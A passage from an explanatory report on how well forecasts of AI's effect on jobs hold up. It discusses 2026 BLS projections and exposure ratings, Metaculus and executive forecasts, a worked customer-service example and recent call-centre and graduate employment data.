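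The scores put broad kinds of work in roughly the right order, with office and sales jobs doing worse than professional ones. In 2003, four categories already gave most of that order without a classifier. There is little evidence that the scores help in choosing between two occupations of the same kind, such as two clerical jobs.

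## What the record implies for forecasts about AI and jobs

The task lists of 2004 and 2013 classed persuasion, creative writing and most other skilled language work as work for people. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do much of that work and have prompted new forecasts. BLS has adjusted some projections for AI, economists have scored occupations for their exposure to language models, and company heads and forecasting websites have estimated how many jobs will disappear.

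### The official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published its latest projections in August 2026. It expects total employment to grow by 3.5 percent, from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, after growing by 10.9 percent in the previous decade. BLS projects that office and administrative support jobs will fall by 4.0 percent, or 752,100, the largest loss of any major group, and names AI as one cause. It expects AI to add jobs elsewhere, with growth of 34.6 percent for data scientists and 7.3 percent for computer and mathematical occupations as a group, down from the 10.1 percent it projected for the group a year earlier.

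According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, analysts used estimates of AI exposure to choose which occupations to study first. They then changed a projection only where they found convincing evidence that AI would matter. For the other projections, they assumed that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. BLS acknowledges that AI may speed up that advance and, in its article on the 2024–34 projections, that its methods "are not designed to account for rapid change".

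BLS's projected total of 176.2 million jobs can't be used to predict whether AI will cause mass unemployment, because BLS assumes roughly full employment in the target year. If its analysts expected AI to eliminate a tenth of all office jobs, their method would mostly move those workers into other occupations and leave the total almost unchanged.

### Exposure scores for language models

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also released its first AI exposure ratings in August 2026. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* explains that BLS combined five sets of scores by outside researchers. Three are theoretical, and two of those are based on whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes. The other two are observed, based on records of what people ask Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot to do. BLS ranked the occupations within each set, took each occupation's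 median rank across the theoretical sets and across the observed sets, and sorted 831 occupations into four categories. The top category has 206 occupations, including web developers and customer service representatives, according to TechInformed.

These categories rank occupations by their exposure relative to one another, so they don't measure how much of anyone's work AI can do. If AI became twice as good at every task, no occupation would change category. The theoretical scores also assume the AI of mid-2023 or earlier. BLS warns that a category is not a forecast of employment, adoption or replacement. Frey and Osborne had also declined to estimate how many jobs would be lost, but people still quoted their 47 percent as a forecast.

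### Company heads and forecasting platforms

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). His forecast has a size and a date, May 2030, but no official statistic counts "entry-level white-collar jobs". Sellers's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that customer support would be "totally gone", which gives an occupation and a size but no date. The research firm Forrester is more specific, and expects that half of call centre staff could lose their jobs to AI by 2030, according to Lenta.ru's *Половине сотрудников кол-центров предрекли потерю работы из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg article.

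Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* collects forecasts from anyone who registers and from five people with strong forecasting records, and publishes the median. The median forecast is that US employment will be 1 percent above its 2025 level in 2027, 0.5 percent below it in 2030 and 4 percent below it in 2035. A 4 percent fall from BLS's 2025 figure would leave 163.5 million jobs, almost 13 million fewer than BLS projects.

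Metaculus treats the BLS projection as a baseline with little or no AI, and attributes most of the gap between that projection and its own forecast to AI. This is only partly right, since BLS has already allowed for AI in many occupations and rules out mass unemployment by assumption. Forecasts for individual occupations make a better comparison. Metaculus forecasters expect significant cuts in the number of software developers by 2035, while BLS expects computing jobs to grow about twice as fast as employment overall, so at least one of them will be clearly wrong.

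### A worked example: customer service representatives

Customer service representatives held 2,666,000 US jobs in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which puts them in its highest exposure category. To turn that rating into a forecast for 2035, a forecaster has to add four assumptions and guess the share of working time that AI could affect, because the rating is only a rank. The example below uses a share of 80 percent in both cases.

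The mild case for labour saving assumes that AI only assists the representative. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports a 2025 study in which an AI assistant raised the number of customer problems solved per hour by 15 percent. That cuts the labour for each problem by 13 percent (1 ÷ 1.15 = 0.87), or about 16 percent on the exposed 80 percent of the work. The 15 percent gain is within the typical range for field experiments, which the review *AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) puts at 15 to 30 percent.

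The severe case assumes that AI handles most customers by itself and saves 75 percent of the time on exposed tasks. With 80 percent adoption, labour falls by 48 percent. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent, so the severe case is close to the top of his range.

Demand is harder to guess. Customers usually pay nothing to contact a company, so cheaper service doesn't lower their price, though it may shorten their wait. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the number of calls to answer is fixed. The severe case is based on that assumption, while in the mild case contacts rise 20 percent because companies offer help they used to ration. New work, such as checking the AI's answers, adds 5 percent to jobs in the mild case and nothing in the severe one.

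| Assumption for 2035 | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of working time on tasks AI could do | 80% | 80% |
| Labour saving on those tasks | 16% | 75% |
| Adoption | 50% | 80% |
| Cut in labour per contact | 6% | 48% |
| Growth in contacts | 20% | 0% |
| New work, as a share of 2025 jobs | 5% | 0% |
| Jobs in 2035 | 3.13 million (+17%) | 1.39 million (−48%) |

In the mild case, the calculation is 0.936 × 1.2 + 0.05 = 1.17. The same exposure rating could therefore mean half a million more jobs or 1.3 million fewer. The next table shows how each case changes when one assumption at a time is switched to its value in the other case.

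| Assumption changed | Mild case (+17%) becomes | Severe case (−48%) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Labour saving | −11% | −10% |
| Adoption | +13% | −30% |
| Demand | −1% | −38% |
| New work | +12% | −43% |

The labour-saving assumption matters most in both directions. Adoption hardly matters if the machine saves little labour, but it is the next most important assumption if the machine saves a lot. In the mild case, the effect of growth in demand depends on people handling their usual share of the extra contacts. If AI handles all of them, as cash machines handled the extra withdrawals, the result is a fall of 1 percent, the same as with no growth in demand.

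BLS's own forecasts for this occupation offer a check. The figures for 2022 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*.

| Projection | Jobs in base year | Jobs projected for target year | Latest count since |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–32 | 2,983,000 | 2,820,000 | 2,814,000 in 2024 |
| 2024–34 | 2,814,000 | 2,660,000 | 2,666,000 in 2025 |
| 2025–35 | 2,666,000 | 2,524,000 | |

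BLS projected falls of about 5 percent for both 2022–32 and 2024–34. The first took two years, and nearly all of the second happened in one. A survey of employers shows a similar drop of 130,180 jobs, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025, according to the Daily Herald. Some of this may be companies reversing their pandemic hiring or moving the work abroad, and employment could recover before the target years. But BLS got the direction right and underestimated the size of the fall, as it did with typists.

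If the occupation kept its share of all jobs, it would have 2.76 million in 2035. If it kept losing jobs at the 2022–25 rate, about 106,000 a year, it would have 1.61 million, a fall of 40 percent. BLS projects a 5 percent fall. Heppner found that BLS understates shifts in the mix of jobs by a factor of two to three, and correcting for that would make the fall 11 to 16 percent, although the factor describes all occupations together and may not apply to this one. A fall of 15 to 40 percent therefore looks more likely than either a constant share or the BLS projection. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how many customers' problems AI will be able to settle without a person.

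### Does the record carry over to AI?

People who expect AI to follow the pattern of earlier computers usually point first to slow adoption. BLS notes that job losses from technology typically take longer than technologists expect. Word processors went on sale long before typists' jobs began to disappear, and most bakeries never bought the continuous mixer. Only 15 percent of American workers used AI daily in May 2026, according to Metaculus. Some large companies have dismissed call centre staff and rehired them soon afterwards because, according to the LessWrong post, the AI was not yet good enough and customers prefer people.

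Language models may spread faster than earlier office technology because they need no new equipment. Typists' jobs lasted until managers had networked computers, and nearly every office now has those computers. In 1981 there was one word processor for every 16 typists and secretaries. By mid-2025, less than three years after ChatGPT came out, 46 percent of American adults in one survey were using language models at work, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues note.

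That comparison is somewhat too favourable to AI, because trying a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a department around it, and the large savings usually come from reorganising. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that productivity gains were smaller in real workplaces than in controlled trials, and that traditional companies often changed little even when individual workers became faster. One Metaculus forecaster expects new companies built around AI to displace the older ones, which would take several years. The forecaster also notes that jobs can disappear slowly even when the technology behind them is practically obsolete. The number of photo processing workers took five years to halve, from 2010 to 2015.

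Whether rising demand will protect jobs from AI is also disputed. Tellers, cashiers and programmers kept their jobs for decades because people bought more of what they helped to provide and a person still had to do part of the work. Tellers still handled deposits and customers' problems after cash machines arrived, and programmers with better tools still had to decide what the software should do. Current models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, including many of those decisions. On a test of real programming problems, AI models solved 4.4 percent in 2023 and 71.7 percent in 2024. If AI can do a whole job, it can also do the extra work created when lower prices increase demand.

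Someone who trusts the record could answer that forecasters have often mistaken part of a job for the whole. Hinton, for example, thought of radiologists as people who read scans. One Metaculus forecaster similarly argues that in 2030 many jobs will still need a person for some part, even after AI takes over the rest.

The record also shows that forecasters who counted only existing jobs missed new ones, such as those of the million computer engineers and scientists working in 2000. Forecasters still do this, and Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues know of no academic study that systematically predicts the new occupations AI will create. Some of these occupations may already exist. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that in a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026, about 6 percent said they had found a job that did not exist before AI.

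People got the new jobs of the 1990s because computers couldn't do them. If AI learns a new task about as quickly as a person can be trained for it, new work may not create jobs for people. This may be the largest difference between AI and every earlier machine in the record. The difference is least likely to matter where customers want a person, as they do with sommeliers. Teachers have high exposure scores, but Metaculus forecasters expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs because schools and parents will want adults in classrooms.

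Most of the record also concerns occupations that shrank while similar ones were growing. Swedish workers in declining occupations lost little on average, partly because they could move to other work. That is harder if AI affects the similar occupations too. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* found that half of the call centre workers who changed jobs in the middle-income countries it examined went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. BLS expects those occupations to lose jobs in the United States. So far, though, the rest of the economy has kept hiring.

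On these arguments, the record is a better guide to 2030 than to 2035. Companies reorganise slowly, whatever the machine can do, which should hold back job losses for a few years. By 2035 the outcome depends more on whether AI still leaves part of the job to people, and the record of past machines is little help in predicting that. The Metaculus forecaster who thinks many jobs will still need a person in 2030 also expects new jobs and cheaper services to limit the losses by then, but not in 2035. The same forecaster allows, however, that a political backlash or a technical obstacle could slow AI down.

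### What happened to call centres

If AI is already replacing people anywhere, call centres are a likely place. Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year in each of the latest eight quarters and in none of the 62 before them, going back to 2009. The fall began in rich countries, and the most recent quarter had the steepest drop. In middle-income countries, call centre jobs grew in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or declined while the others kept growing.

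The opposite has happened in the Philippines, one of the main places companies send this work. The industry's association there reports that contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, for a total of 1.68 million. It has cut its 2028 target for the wider outsourcing industry from 2.5 million workers to 2.14 million at best. Reaching that number would require growth of about 4 percent a year, roughly the pace of 2025. In a Straits Times opinion column, the economist JC Punongbayan suggests that the lower target was partly a correction of an ambitious one.

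Both sets of figures could be right. The Philippine count includes office services other than calls and stops at 2025, while Revelio's runs into 2026. Companies can also cut their call centres in rich countries and send part of the work to Manila. AI may encourage this. Fortune (2026) quotes the economist Emma Harrington, who thinks countries can trade labour more easily "when language can be traded more seamlessly". A forecaster who looked only at American customer service jobs could blame automation for losses that came from trade, as others did with electronics assemblers.

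Employment has fallen 5.3 percent in almost three years, far less than the half that Forrester expects by 2030. To meet that forecast, it would have to fall by about 15 percent a year for four years from the latest count. That is conceivable given how quickly AI's abilities are improving, but employment would have to fall far faster than it has so far.

### Young workers and the missing hires

The best evidence on entry-level jobs comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, uses these records to compare people aged 22 to 25 in occupations more and less exposed to AI. In the November 2025 version, employment in the more exposed group had fallen 16 percent behind. In the August 2026 revision, with data through June, the gap was 19 percent. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer young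 people, not because they dismissed more. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the losses were mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and allow for higher interest rates. But it shrinks when they allow for education, part of it predates generative AI, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. They describe the results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

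Studies of new graduates disagree. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because more of them took jobs in lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in unemployment among all recent graduates in the summer of 2026. It quotes Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, who had worried that graduates could face their highest unemployment in years. That did not show up that summer.

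The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A computing graduate who takes a shop job still counts as employed, so earnings fall while unemployment stays the same. Losses among the most exposed graduates can also disappear in an average for all graduates. Still, lower employment in the exposed subjects should have raised unemployment a little unless those graduates stopped looking for work, so another year of data would help.

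### Little change in the totals

The Budget Lab at Yale University found no clear link between AI use and changes in employment, first in June 2026 and again on October 14, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In June, it found that the mix of occupations was changing about as fast as when computers spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s, though somewhat faster in the first months, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

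The resemblance to the 1980s is less reassuring than it sounds, since typists' jobs also held up through that decade before they collapsed.

Other totals do show a shortfall in white-collar jobs. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that compared white-collar employment with its 2005–19 trend. There were about 31.9 million of these jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the trend implied. The number had fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap, according to the study.

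Extending a trend is a naive way to forecast, and such forecasts have a mixed record. But slower overall job growth doesn't explain this gap, because total employment grew by about 0.8 percent a year both from 2005 to 2019 and from 2019 to 2025, according to BLS. Something slowed white-collar hiring in particular, and AI is one of several possible causes.

Asking workers whether they lost a job to AI would miss most of this, because people who weren't hired have no lost job to report, and workers often can't know why their employer let them go. About 3 percent of those in the YouGov survey said they had lost a job to AI since 2023.

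### Making and reading these forecasts

A forecast about AI and jobs should give estimates for at least two dates. An estimate for 2030 tests assumptions about adoption, and one for 2035 tests assumptions about what AI can do. If a forecaster gives only 2035 and the number of customer service representatives is unchanged in 2030, nobody can tell whether the forecast is failing or the forecaster expected the decline to come later. A forecast also needs a category that statisticians count. Amodei could make his forecast testable by listing the occupations he has in mind and the age group he counts as entry-level.

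A forecast should give a range with a probability attached. "Between 1.6 and 2.3 million customer service representatives in 2035, with 80 percent probability" can turn out to be wrong. One outcome can't show whether the 80 percent was right, but many outcomes can. If a forecaster gives such ranges for 50 occupations, about 40 of the outcomes should fall inside them. If 49 do, the ranges were too wide to be useful, and if 25 do, the forecaster was overconfident. Metaculus collects full probability distributions, so anyone can check this later, although the hub displays only medians.

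The forecaster should also name in advance the naive forecast to be used for comparison. For customer service representatives in 2035, assuming a constant share of employment gives 2.76 million and extending the recent trend gives 1.61 million, so almost any forecast will be more accurate than one of them. A forecaster who waited until 2035 to pick the comparison could choose whichever had turned out less accurate.

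Forecasters can settle the remaining arguments about scoring by agreeing on a plan before anyone knows whose forecasts it will favor. The plan should name the survey, the occupation code, the measures of error, and what happens if the official categories change. Metaculus has done much of this. It scores its occupation forecasts against BLS's employer survey and will map any new categories back to those of 2025. The plan should also score whether forecasts got the direction of change right.

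AI models now make job forecasts too, which creates a new problem: a model looks better at forecasting than it is if its training data already includes the outcome. Osborn, Valecha and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Forecasts AI Jobs*, therefore set strict time limits when they tested models on job advertisements, giving them figures up to one date and scoring them on later ones. Testing a current model on typists in 1988 wouldn't show how well it forecasts, since its training data covers what happened to them.

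Readers can learn a good deal from which assumptions a forecast includes. An exposure score covers none of the four in the worked example. A company's estimate of the labour its product saves covers one, and the company has a reason to choose a high number. A forecast that leaves out demand and new work will probably be too pessimistic, unless AI does the extra work as well. Readers can check whether an alarming forecast assumes that AI will do this work, and whether a reassuring one has good grounds for assuming that it won't.

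Employment totals are a late signal for updating forecasts, as they were for tellers and typists. For customer service, an earlier signal would be the share of customers' problems that AI resolves without a human agent or a second call. Companies know this figure but rarely publish it. If they reported it regularly, forecasters could use a measurement in place of the guess with the widest range in the worked example, a labour saving of 16 to 75 percent.
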